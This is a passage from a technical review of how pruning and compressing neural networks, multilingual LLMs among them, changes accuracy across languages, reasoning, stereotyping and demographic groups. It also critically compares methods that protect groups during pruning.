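Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models*, calibrated in seven languages and removed half the weights. The table shows perplexity for the 8-billion-weight Llama-3 model, where lower is better. Only figures in the same row are comparable because the model splits each language into tokens differently.

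| Test language | Wanda, English calibration | Wanda, same language | SparseGPT, English calibration | SparseGPT, same language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 39.1 | 26.3 | 34.4 | 17.2 |
| Swahili | 35.5 | 24.0 | 28.6 | 14.0 |
| Chinese | 26.0 | 24.4 | 23.1 | 17.2 |
| Russian | 15.8 | 12.5 | 13.6 | 9.9 |
| German | 17.6 | 15.0 | 14.7 | 12.1 |

Calibrating in the test language cut perplexity for Arabic and Swahili by about a third with Wanda and by half with SparseGPT. SparseGPT probably gains more because it also adjusts the remaining weights to fit the calibration text. English perplexity rose only slightly, for example from 13.0 to 14.0 when SparseGPT was calibrated in Arabic. The calibration and test texts came from the same web collection, so part of the benefit may come from matching style rather than language.

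Calibrating in the test language helped less reliably with answering questions. It gave the best result in 26 of 50 comparisons, 18 with SparseGPT and 8 with Wanda, whereas chance alone would give about seven. The calibration language can still matter a great deal. On an English reading test, the SparseGPT model scored 71.4% when calibrated in English and 50.0% when calibrated in Chinese.

*M-Wanda* (2025) questions the common practice of pruning multilingual models to 50% sparsity. In Llama models of several sizes, perplexity rose substantially between 45% and 50% sparsity, especially in underrepresented languages. English perplexity did not rise this way when the calibration text was only English, as it was in the original Wanda study. The 8-billion-weight model pruned to 50% also did no better than the dense 3-billion-weight model, so a smaller dense model is the better first option for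 an engineer who needs a small multilingual model.

Calibration language also matters when engineers remove larger parts of a model. *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) studies the removal of whole blocks of layers. *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem when engineers remove some of a model's experts, which are subnetworks that each process only some of the tokens.

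### Losses in languages with less data

Pruning can lower accuracy much more in some languages than in others. In *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), removing half the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda lowered accuracy on open questions by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili.

A broader comparison, *UNICOMP* (Von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), seems to contradict this. The researchers tested pruning, quantization and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, on multiple-choice exam questions in 15 languages. They divided each model's accuracy after compression by its accuracy before, and found no consistent extra loss in low-resource languages, which have little training text.

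However, guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, which inflates this ratio most where the model is least accurate. The last column of the table is not from the study; it shows the ratio after subtracting 25 points from every accuracy. The figures are for LLaMA-3.1-8B. AWQ and GPTQ are 4-bit quantization methods.

| Method | Accuracy, high-resource | Accuracy, low-resource | Share kept, high / low | Share kept above guessing, high / low |
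|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 60.3% | 47.5% | – | – |
| Wanda, 50% sparsity | 45.1% | 31.8% | 75% / 67% | 57% / 30% |
| SparseGPT, 50% sparsity | 50.2% | 37.4% | 83% / 79% | 71% / 55% |
| Wanda, 2:4 pattern | 32.5% | 28.2% | 54% / 59% | 21% / 14% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 pattern | 38.4% | 30.6% | 64% / 65% | 38% / 25% |
| AWQ | 57.9% | 46.9% | 96% / 99% | 93% / 98% |
| GPTQ | 52.2% | 43.7% | 87% / 92% | 77% / 83% |

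After this correction, every pruned version kept a smaller share of its accuracy above guessing in low-resource languages, while the quantized versions kept a slightly larger share. Pruned versions of Qwen-2.5-7B followed the same pattern. In percentage points, however, accuracy at 50% sparsity fell almost equally in the two sets of languages, by about 15 points each with Wanda and 10 each with SparseGPT. The shares differed because the low-resource languages started with fewer points above guessing.

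The labels are also debatable. Korean and Indonesian are labeled low-resource, but the dense model did better in them than in Arabic or Hindi, which are labeled high-resource.

### A released pruned model

Results by language are particularly useful for models that companies can download. NVIDIA made its Minitron models by removing about half the weights from LLaMA-3.1-8B, either by deleting layers (Depth) or by narrowing them (Width), and then retraining the smaller models by distillation. On English knowledge and common-sense tests, the Depth model kept 92% of the unpruned model's accuracy and the Width model kept 95%.

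That average does not show the large loss in other languages. On the multilingual exam questions, English accuracy fell from 69.8% to 65.8% in the Depth version and 64.3% in the Width version. Average accuracy in the other 14 languages fell from 55.0% to about 41% in both. English led the average of the other languages by 15 points before compression and by 23 to 25 points after.

The losses from one-shot pruning with Wanda were more even, at 11 points in English and 16 in other languages. Minitron's retraining may therefore have restored performance more in English than in other languages, which would be expected if most of the retraining text was English. Von Rad and colleagues did not test this explanation.

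### Facts and hard problems

In 2023, Yin and colleagues proposed the "Junk DNA Hypothesis", the idea that small weights that seem useless on easy tasks hold knowledge a model needs for difficult ones. The *UNICOMP* results fit this hypothesis. After Wanda pruning removed half its weights, LLaMA-3.1-8B kept 84% of its accuracy on the knowledge and common-sense tests, but its accuracy fell from 76.8% to 19.5% on school mathematics problems and from 30.2% to 7.6% on harder ones. Larger models lost less accuracy. On the school problems, the accuracy of a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion weights fell from 41.3% to 4.8%, while that of one with 14 billion fell from 89.3% to 79.0%.

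A simpler explanation is that mathematics problems take many steps, and one mistake can spoil the answer. If pruning lowers the reliability of each step from 98% to 90%, the chance of getting ten steps right falls from 82% to 35%, even if no weights are reserved for hard problems.

The calibration text affects accuracy here too. When von Rad and colleagues replaced web text with mathematics and science questions, the SparseGPT model's accuracy on the school problems rose from 36.9% to 55.0%. Some of the calibration questions came from the same dataset as the test, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of reasoning.

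Von Rad and colleagues conclude that compression largely preserves factual knowledge, but their evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. Even on these, pruning with Wanda cut LLaMA's accuracy on exam questions in many subjects from 61.4% to 40.6%, removing more than half of its advantage over guessing. Kurz and colleagues asked open factual questions. The table shows F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, for dense models and for models pruned by half with Wanda after calibration in the test language.

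| Language | Llama-3 8B | Share kept | Aya-23 8B | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 38.3 → 19.4 | 51% | 46.8 → 17.5 | 37% |
| Spanish | 27.2 → 11.8 | 43% | 31.0 → 10.6 | 34% |
| German | 26.8 → 6.0 | 22% | 28.8 → 8.4 | 29% |
| Russian | 16.4 → 5.5 | 34% | 22.7 → 7.7 | 34% |
| Arabic | 8.9 → 0.9 | 10% | 14.8 → 6.3 | 43% |

The table leaves out Chinese, in which both dense models scored below 3. Among the other five languages, Llama-3 kept the largest share of its score in English and almost nothing in Arabic. Aya-23, which its developers trained specifically for many languages, kept the largest share in Arabic. The advantage of English therefore depends on the model, but both models lost about half or more of their score in each of the five languages.

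*The Benchmark Illusion* suggests that results differ between the two kinds of test because a pruned model can still pick the right answer from a list when it can no longer produce it. The study used the same 200 questions per language with and without answer options. A company that tests a pruned chatbot only on multiple-choice questions could miss this loss.

Wu and colleagues found larger proportional losses on well-known facts, but none of these other tests separates rare facts from common ones. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) studied memorized passages. Pruning redundant units of the attention mechanism, called heads, greatly reduced how often models repeated training text word for word, while performance on the benchmark that guided the pruning stayed level or improved. This is only indirect evidence about rare knowledge, because a model can forget the wording of a passage and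 still know the fact in it.

### Stereotyped answers

Proskurina and colleagues used three tests of stereotyping on nine language models. UnQover measures how often a model chooses "not stated" when the text gives no basis for answering a question, such as which of two named people will fail a driving test. BBQ is similar. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model finds a stereotyped sentence more probable than its opposite. The calibration text consisted of pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, so the results may not hold if the models are calibrated on ordinary web text.

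Whether pruning increased stereotyping depended heavily on the test. Using SparseGPT to remove a quarter of the weights made BBQ scores worse in eight of the nine models. UnQover scores got worse in five models and better in four. CrowS-Pairs scores got worse in four, better in four and stayed the same in one.

Magnitude pruning did clearer damage at the same sparsity, but accuracy on general exam questions (MMLU) alone would not have revealed it. LLaMA's UnQover score fell from 30.1% to 17.9%, while its MMLU accuracy hardly changed, from 63.2% to 62.5%. Qwen-2.5's UnQover score fell from 73.2% to 51.4%, while its MMLU accuracy fell by only 3.5 points.

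The next table shows UnQover scores after pruning with SparseGPT, with MMLU accuracy in brackets. Random guessing gives about 33% on UnQover and 25% on MMLU.

| Model | Dense | 25% sparsity | 50% sparsity | 2:4 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 73.2% (68.7%) | 72.4% (68.5%) | 78.4% (62.2%) | 28.5% (50.4%) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 30.1% (63.2%) | 27.3% (62.7%) | 27.4% (47.7%) | 31.6% (27.1%) |
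| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 17.4% (48.6%) | 13.5% (48.2%) | 16.9% (41.3%) | 31.7% (30.3%) |

Vicuna's UnQover score nearly doubled with the 2:4 pattern, but this may not mean that the model stereotyped less. Both of its scores were by then close to the level of guessing, and a biased model can appear to improve on this test just because pruning has reduced it to guessing.

Adding 256 ordinary chat conversations to the calibration text raised Qwen's UnQover score under the 2:4 pattern from 28.5% to 42.5%. The effect of the text's content was less simple than the Swahili example might suggest. With a debiasing version of SparseGPT, calibrating on sentence pairs about religion gave better results on gender questions (58.5%) than calibrating on pairs about gender (55.5%).

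### Fairness scores that rise when a model fails

Von Rad and colleagues warn about a similar problem in their fairness score, which averages results on stereotypes, disparagement and preferences between social groups. In one preference test, the model scores well if it does not comply with pressure to favour a group. The dense LLaMA scored 0 on this test. Pruning with the 2:4 pattern raised the score to 44.2 with Wanda and 39.2 with SparseGPT.

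This is probably because these models had become worse at following instructions of any kind. On a separate instruction-following test, they scored only 44% and 52% as high as the dense model. Yet their overall fairness scores were 93.5% and 90.3% of the dense model's, the highest among the compressed LLaMA models. If the score on the forced-choice test had stayed at 0, those figures would have been 78.4% and 77.0%, below the 85.0% for Wanda with unstructured pruning at 50% sparsity.

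The fairness score also treats two disparagement results as better when higher, although the paper labels them as better when lower. As a result, one distilled model reaches 124% of its original's fairness. Across all the compressed models, fairness did not correlate significantly with performance (0.36), but a score with these flaws is weak evidence for or against a connection.

### Whose opinions reach the summary

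Pruning could also change how fairly a model represents other people's views. *Less Is More?* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) tested this by having three models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights summarise sets of political tweets and product reviews. A fair summary keeps the original balance of left-wing and right-wing opinions, or of positive and negative ones. The researchers compared five pruning methods and seven calibration sets at 10% to 40% sparsity.

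They conclude that fairness generally falls as sparsity rises, but their raw scores for the two standard methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, show little sign of this. One of their four measures of imbalance is 0 for a balanced summary and 1 or −1 at the extremes. On this measure, averaged over the calibration sets, the size of the imbalance shrank as sparsity rose from 10% to 40% in nine of twelve combinations of model, task and method. No average changed by more than about 0.025. Models differed from each other much more. On reviews, the imbalance was about 0.4 for Gemma and less than 0.2 for TinyLlama.

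Huang and colleagues also conclude that the pruning method affects fairness more than the calibration text does. Scores on the same measure varied more between methods than between calibration sets, by 14% for tweets and 40% for reviews. But every calibration set consisted of English tweets or reviews, so the comparison gives little evidence about text in other languages.

Some of the study's figures also conflict. For Llama 3 pruned with Wanda after calibration on right-wing tweets, the study reports a fairness loss of 0.142 relative to the dense model at 20% sparsity, but a gain of 0.082 at 30%. The raw scores at those levels are almost the same, at −0.168 and −0.158.

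## Methods that protect groups during pruning and what they show about the cause

A pruned network can lose more accuracy on some groups because too few weights remain, or because the training objective and the pruning rule favour average accuracy. Attempts to reduce the unequal loss help distinguish these explanations. If changing the objective or the mask lets a network of the same sparsity perform well on every group, then a network of that sparsity has enough capacity. A failed attempt is weaker evidence for a lack of capacity, because the method may be poor.

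Training and test results need to be examined separately, because a network with enough capacity to fit a group's training examples can still fail on new ones.

### Equal losses for every group

Tran and colleagues traced unequal damage to gradient norms and curvature, so the direct repair would force both to be equal across groups during training. Computing them at every step takes too long. They use a simpler condition instead:

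minimise J(W) subject to J_a(W) = J(W) for every group a,

where J is the average loss on all the data and J_a is the average loss on group a. In practice, training adds a penalty when a group's loss differs from the average, and increases the penalty while the difference persists.

The shortcut is more than ten times faster than the full method, but its results can be worse. On SVHN's house numbers, the full method reached 85.7% accuracy with a gap of 12.7 points between the best and worst digits, while the shortcut reached 79.5% with a gap of 19.7 points. For gender on UTKFace, the shortcut gave the smaller gap.

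The next table shows the results of applying the shortcut after pruning in the small network that classifies ethnicity on UTKFace. The gap is between the age groups with the highest and lowest accuracy.

| Sparsity | Accuracy, unrepaired → repaired | Gap, unrepaired → repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54.6% → 53.8% | 17.9 → 17.2 points |
| 50% | 54.5% → 53.2% | 18.6 → 16.1 |
| 70% | 52.9% → 49.7% | 15.2 → 16.3 |
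| 90% | 55.9% → 47.2% | 13.4 → 5.0 |

At 90% sparsity, the repair removed most of the gap but lowered accuracy by 8.7 points. A network that predicted "White" for every photograph would score about 42%, only five points less than the repaired one.

Much of the narrowing came from lowering the best group's accuracy. The best group scores at least the average, so its accuracy was at least 55.9% before the repair. Afterwards it was at most 52.2%, which is the 47.2% average plus the remaining 5.0-point gap. The worst group's accuracy was at least 42.5% before and at most 47.2% after, so it gained at most 4.7 points and may have gained nothing.

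The accuracy lost to the repair rose from 0.8 points at 30% sparsity to 8.7 at 90%, as expected if the network were running out of capacity. But the gap without repair was smaller at 90% sparsity than at 30%, so it is unclear whether pruning caused the inequality the repair corrected.

Results were better with larger networks. With a ResNet-50 on UTKFace and a VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the repaired networks had smaller gaps than ordinary pruned ones at similar accuracy. Repairing the pruned network often worked better than repairing only the dense one, especially at high sparsity. These results suggest that the objective caused at least part of the gap, but they do not confirm the gradient theory, because training for equal losses should narrow accuracy gaps whatever caused them.

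### Limiting each group's excess loss

Hashemizadeh and colleagues judge pruning by how much each group's accuracy changes from the dense network, so they object to equal losses across groups as a target. Suppose a dense network scores 90% on one group and 70% on another, and a repaired sparse network scores 82% and 78%. The gap between the groups has fallen from 20 points to 4, but the disparity by their measure is 16 points, because one group has dropped 8 points and the other has gained 8.

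Their method instead limits each group's excess accuracy gap, ψ_g, or how much more accuracy it loses than the whole dataset does:

minimise L(W) subject to ψ_g ≤ ε for every group g.

L is the ordinary loss and ε is a tolerance chosen in advance, such as two percentage points. Each group has a multiplier λ_g, starting at zero, that sets how strongly training protects it. After each batch of examples,

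λ_g ← max(0, λ_g + η(ψ_g − ε)),

where η is a step size. With a tolerance of 2 points and η = 0.1 per point, a group with an excess loss of 5 points has its multiplier raised by 0.3. If the excess falls to 1 point, the multiplier falls by 0.1 at each update until it reaches zero.

Accuracy changes in jumps, so it provides no gradient for adjusting the weights. The method therefore uses accuracy to update the multipliers and the ordinary loss to update the weights. A batch may contain only one or two members of a small group, so the method estimates accuracy from each group's most recent examples across several batches. This adds almost no computation to fine-tuning.

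The table shows the largest difference in accuracy loss between any two groups, in percentage points, on training and test data. Hashemizadeh and colleagues used gradual magnitude pruning and averaged five runs. The UTKFace groups combine race and gender, the FairFace groups are races, and the CIFAR-100 groups are its classes.

| Dataset, sparsity | Ordinary fine-tuning, train / test | Equal losses, train / test | Limited excess loss, train / test |
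|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, 90% | 11.5 / 8.9 | 3.2 / 11.4 | 2.4 / 6.0 |
| UTKFace, 92.5% | 34.2 / 8.8 | 11.1 / 16.3 | 3.8 / 10.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 92.5% | 3.7 / 26.2 | 6.7 / 24.2 | 2.4 / 25.0 |
| FairFace, 99% | 3.9 / 4.2 | 8.8 / 6.0 | 3.5 / 4.3 |

The training results for UTKFace at 92.5% sparsity are strong evidence against a simple capacity explanation. The limit reduced the disparity from 34.2 points to 3.8 without changing the number of weights, while training accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 93.4%. The network could therefore fit every group about equally well, although ordinary fine-tuning did not produce that result.

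On test data, the same change did not reduce the disparity, which was 8.8 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 10.8 with the limit, a difference within the variation between runs. At 90% sparsity, the disparity fell from 8.9 to 6.0 points with the limit, but with five runs this could also be chance. Hashemizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that no method they tested, including their own, reliably reduced disparity on new data.

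These figures are also relevant to the memorization theory. With ordinary fine-tuning at 92.5% sparsity, the worst-affected group lost 30.7 points more accuracy than average on training images, but no group lost over 3.6 points more than average on test images. Forgetting many of a group's training images therefore did little harm to accuracy on its new images, and relearning them brought no clear benefit. In a mixed group such as "Others", memorizing some examples may do little to help the network classify new ones.

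The large test disparity on CIFAR-100 may be mostly noise, because each class has only 100 test images. If pruning gave each image a 10% chance of changing from right to wrong and a 10% chance of changing from wrong to right, the change in a class's accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Among 100 classes, the difference between the largest and smallest change would be about 22 points, even though pruning affected every class equally. No training method can remove differences caused by this noise.

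Keeping the network that had the best average test accuracy during fine-tuning, a common practice, seemed to make accuracy loss more unequal. When Hashemizadeh and colleagues did this on UTKFace at 90% sparsity, average test accuracy rose by 1.4 points, but the largest excess loss on test data rose from 3.1 to 6.9 points. Results varied widely between runs, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

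### Choosing weights by group

Another approach changes which weights survive. Lin, Kim and Joo (2022), in *FairGRAPE*, score each weight separately for every group:

I = (g × w)²,

where w is the weight and g is the slope of the group's loss with respect to it. The score approximates the squared change in the group's loss if pruning removed the weight. The method then tries to preserve each group's share of the total score within each layer.

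In this invented example, a layer has four weights and must keep two.

| Weight | Score for group A | Score for group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Group A has 16 of the 22 points, or 73%. Ranking weights by their combined scores would keep weights 1 and 2 and raise A's share to 88%. FairGRAPE first keeps weight 1 for group A. This leaves B with only 10% of the retained score, so the method next picks weight 3, which scores highest for B, and A's share ends at 67%. After selecting weights in every layer, FairGRAPE retrains the network and repeats the process.

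Lin and colleagues tested this on FairFace, whose images are more evenly split across races than UTKFace's. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a ResNet-34 lost at 99% sparsity when classifying race. SNIP, unlike FairGRAPE, ignores groups when it scores weights.

| Group | Images | Dense accuracy | Lottery ticket procedure | SNIP | FairGRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18,612 | 73.9% | 4.2 | −0.2 | 1.7 |
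| Hispanic | 14,990 | 59.6% | 26.6 | 15.1 | 12.1 |
| East Asian | 13,837 | 77.6% | 3.5 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Indian | 13,835 | 75.4% | 13.7 | 9.4 | 5.2 |
| Black | 13,789 | 83.2% | 4.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Southeast Asian | 12,210 | 66.9% | 23.4 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Middle Eastern | 10,425 | 66.2% | 35.8 | 31.4 | 17.6 |

FairGRAPE had the best overall accuracy, 65.1%, and the most even losses across groups. The three groups that lost the most accuracy also had the lowest accuracy before pruning. Hispanic faces were the second most common in the dataset, so rarity cannot explain their large loss.

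The advantage over lottery tickets is partly an artefact of how the networks were retrained. All the iterative methods retrained for only five epochs after each cut, but the lottery ticket procedure also reset the weights each time, so its networks had more to relearn. Its subnetworks reached only 57.1% accuracy, compared with 72.0% for the dense network, so they were far from winning tickets.

When the network classified gender instead, the racial groups were no longer the classes it had to predict, and FairGRAPE's advantage over SNIP almost disappeared. Overall accuracy was 90.5% with FairGRAPE and 90.4% with SNIP. The difference between the largest and smallest accuracy losses across races was 2.3 points with both methods.

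Ordinary fine-tuning can produce even smaller differences in accuracy loss between races. Hashemizadeh and colleagues compared their results with the published FairGRAPE figures for the same dataset, architecture and sparsity. Gradual magnitude pruning with ordinary fine-tuning reached 65.2% accuracy, and the largest difference in accuracy loss between races was 4.2 points, compared with 15.9 for FairGRAPE. The two studies trained their networks differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of which weights were kept, but it shows that a network with 1% of its weights can have fairly even losses without group protection.

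Lin and colleagues also tried a simpler fix for gender classification on UTKFace, calculating the pruning scores only from images of people who were not white. Accuracy losses became more uneven across races, with their standard deviation rising from 1.62 to 1.90 points with SNIP and from 1.77 to 2.31 with GraSP, a method that tries to preserve the strength of the training signal. Lin and colleagues conclude that rebalancing the data is not enough.

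The results for GraSP seem more favourable when judged by accuracy rather than disparity. Scoring on minority images raised accuracy by 1.2 points for Black and Asian faces and by 2.1 points for Indian faces, while accuracy on white faces barely changed. Disparity rose because the gains were uneven. With SNIP, scoring on minority images lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on Black faces and 1.5 points on Asian faces.

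### Learning the mask and the weights together

FairGRAPE uses group labels to choose which weights to keep, but then trains them normally. *Integrating Fairness and Model Pruning Through Bi-level Optimization* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds a fairness penalty to both steps. For a given mask, the method searches for weights that keep the average loss low and the accuracy of two groups similar. It then adjusts the mask according to how well the network performs with those weights. Each mask entry can take any value between zero and one during the search, so the mask can change gradually.

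The experiments measured how accurately networks predicted attributes such as blond hair from photographs of men and women. An ablation on the blond-hair task removed each of the two penalties in turn. Without the penalty on the mask, the pruned ResNet-10 was less accurate and had a larger accuracy gap between men and women. Without the penalty on the weights, overall accuracy hardly changed, but the gap was larger, especially at high sparsity. The networks were compared at the same sparsity, so the number of remaining weights alone did not determine the gap.

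Equal accuracy for men and women is a poor target on this task. Hooker and colleagues' dense networks made more errors on women overall, even though they missed most blond men. A network could therefore close the gap by making more mistakes on men, without recognising any more blond men.

### Tickets selected for fairness

In *Fair Scratch Tickets*, Tang, Yao and colleagues left the random weights of a ResNet-18 untrained and learned only the mask. They scored each weight, kept the highest-scoring weights in each layer, and adjusted the scores to reduce both classification errors and a fairness penalty. On two face datasets, the resulting subnetworks performed nearly as well as dense networks trained with the same penalty, and sometimes better.

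Keeping 10% of the weights worked best with the main penalty on CelebA. Results were worse at 5%, which Tang and colleagues attribute to a lack of capacity. Results were also worse at 80%, because a network that keeps most of its random weights still behaves much like a random network. The effect at 80% is specific to untrained weights, so it does not imply that an ordinary trained network becomes fairer when 90% of its weights are removed.

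When Tang and colleagues trained the surviving weights with the fairness penalty, even randomly chosen subnetworks with 10% of the weights matched the dense network on one CelebA task. At that size, neither capacity nor the choice of weights limited the result. With 0.1% of the weights, random subnetworks failed, while carefully selected ones did better.

However, the paper's main measure is demographic parity, the difference between two groups in the share of positive answers. About 24% of women and 2% of men in CelebA are blond, so a network that classified everyone correctly would have a difference of about 22 points, and a network could reach zero only by misclassifying some people. The paper therefore shows that sparse networks can satisfy this fairness measure, but it does not directly test whether they preserve each group's accuracy.

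Its theoretical guarantee can also fail for small groups. Under the theorem, a subnetwork that closely imitates a fair network will be almost as fair, provided that few training examples lie near the boundary between the two answers. Suppose that ten of 1,000 examples lie near the boundary and group B has 50 members. By this theorem, the difference between groups in the share of positive answers can grow by at most one percentage point. But if all ten examples belong to B and switch to positive, the share of positive answers in B rises by 20 percentage points. A valid guarantee would have to limit the share of borderline examples in each group separately.

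In *Efficient DNN-Powered Software with Fair Sparse Models*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue that both the choice of ticket and its training contribute to disparity. Their method, Ballot, finds and removes units on which improving average accuracy conflicts with improving accuracy in the weaker classes. It also adjusts the learning rate during training. If the finished network is less fair than the dense one, Ballot returns to earlier weights and retrains until the results stop improving.

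Ballot improved fairness, measured by how much accuracy varies between classes, by an average of 34% over standard lottery tickets and 36% over Fair Scratch Tickets. These averages combine the effects of the mask, the learning rate and the repeated attempts. Repeated attempts can also favour lucky runs, so a valid comparison needs test data that wasn't used to decide when to stop.

In a simpler experiment in the same paper, Gao and colleagues isolated the effect of training length by training one CIFAR-100 ticket at 95% sparsity for between 50 and 1,000 epochs. The ticket had the highest accuracy and the smallest differences between classes at 250 epochs, and did worst when training was too short. The mask and the number of weights were the same in every run, so a large accuracy gap between classes in a briefly trained ticket is not evidence that the ticket lacks capacity.

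### Removing a misleading cue

The spurious-cue theory suggests that removing weights could sometimes help a minority group. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, tested PRUSC, a method meant to remove a network's reliance on such cues without using group labels. They found that in a dense network trained to recognise blond hair, images with similar internal representations tended to share a gender as well as a hair colour. Eight automatically formed clusters separated men from women with 97% purity.

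PRUSC uses these clusters in place of groups. It selects about a tenth of the training data, balanced by class. This subset includes images that fall in a cluster dominated by another class, such as blond people among mostly dark-haired ones. PRUSC then freezes the weights and learns a mask that brings images of the same class from different clusters closer together and pushes images in the same cluster apart. Finally, it fine-tunes the subnetwork on the balanced data.

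The table compares ordinary dense networks with PRUSC networks that have lost about half their weights. "Last layer only" means Le and colleagues kept the dense network and retrained just its final layer on the balanced data. ISIC contains photographs of skin lesions, with coloured patches beside many benign lesions but no malignant ones. The researchers added patches to some malignant test images to create the missing group.

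| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy: dense | Last layer only | PRUSC | Average accuracy: dense → PRUSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 49.7% | 67.7% | 89.7% | 90.1% → 91.0% |
| ISIC | 34.4% | 48.8% | 75.1% | 86.9% → 86.1% |
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 75.5% | 82.5% | 91.5% → 89.4% |

With only half the weights, the network performed much better on the worst groups than the dense network had. Ordinary training, rather than a shortage of weights, therefore caused most of the original gap on CelebA and ISIC.

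The comparison does not show how much pruning contributed. PRUSC also used a different loss and fine-tuned the remaining weights on balanced data, while the "last layer only" control changed far fewer weights. A better control would train all the weights of the dense network with the same data and loss. If that network did equally well, the benefit would come from the new objective and would not require pruning.

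### Group labels and average accuracy

Most of these methods require a group label for each training example. Such labels are often missing, and in face datasets they record how annotators perceived a person's race or gender. When Lin and colleagues replaced the race labels with seven automatically formed clusters, the standard deviation of FairGRAPE's losses rose from 6.1 to 7.4 points, still below SNIP's 10.7. Clusters can provide part of the benefit if they correspond to the groups of interest.

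Other methods need less information. The robust training that Hansen and Søgaard applied to lottery tickets uses no group labels, though its benefit was uncertain. Iofinova and colleagues' threshold adjustment needs only the correct answers. Debias-SparseGPT uses pairs of sentences instead of labels, but it addresses stereotyped answers rather than accuracy. Le and colleagues tuned PRUSC without group labels, but an engineer would still need such labels on test images to check whether the worst group had improved.

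Tran and colleagues' repair reduced average accuracy the most, by almost nine points, while Hashemizadeh and colleagues' limit kept test accuracy within about half a point of ordinary fine-tuning.
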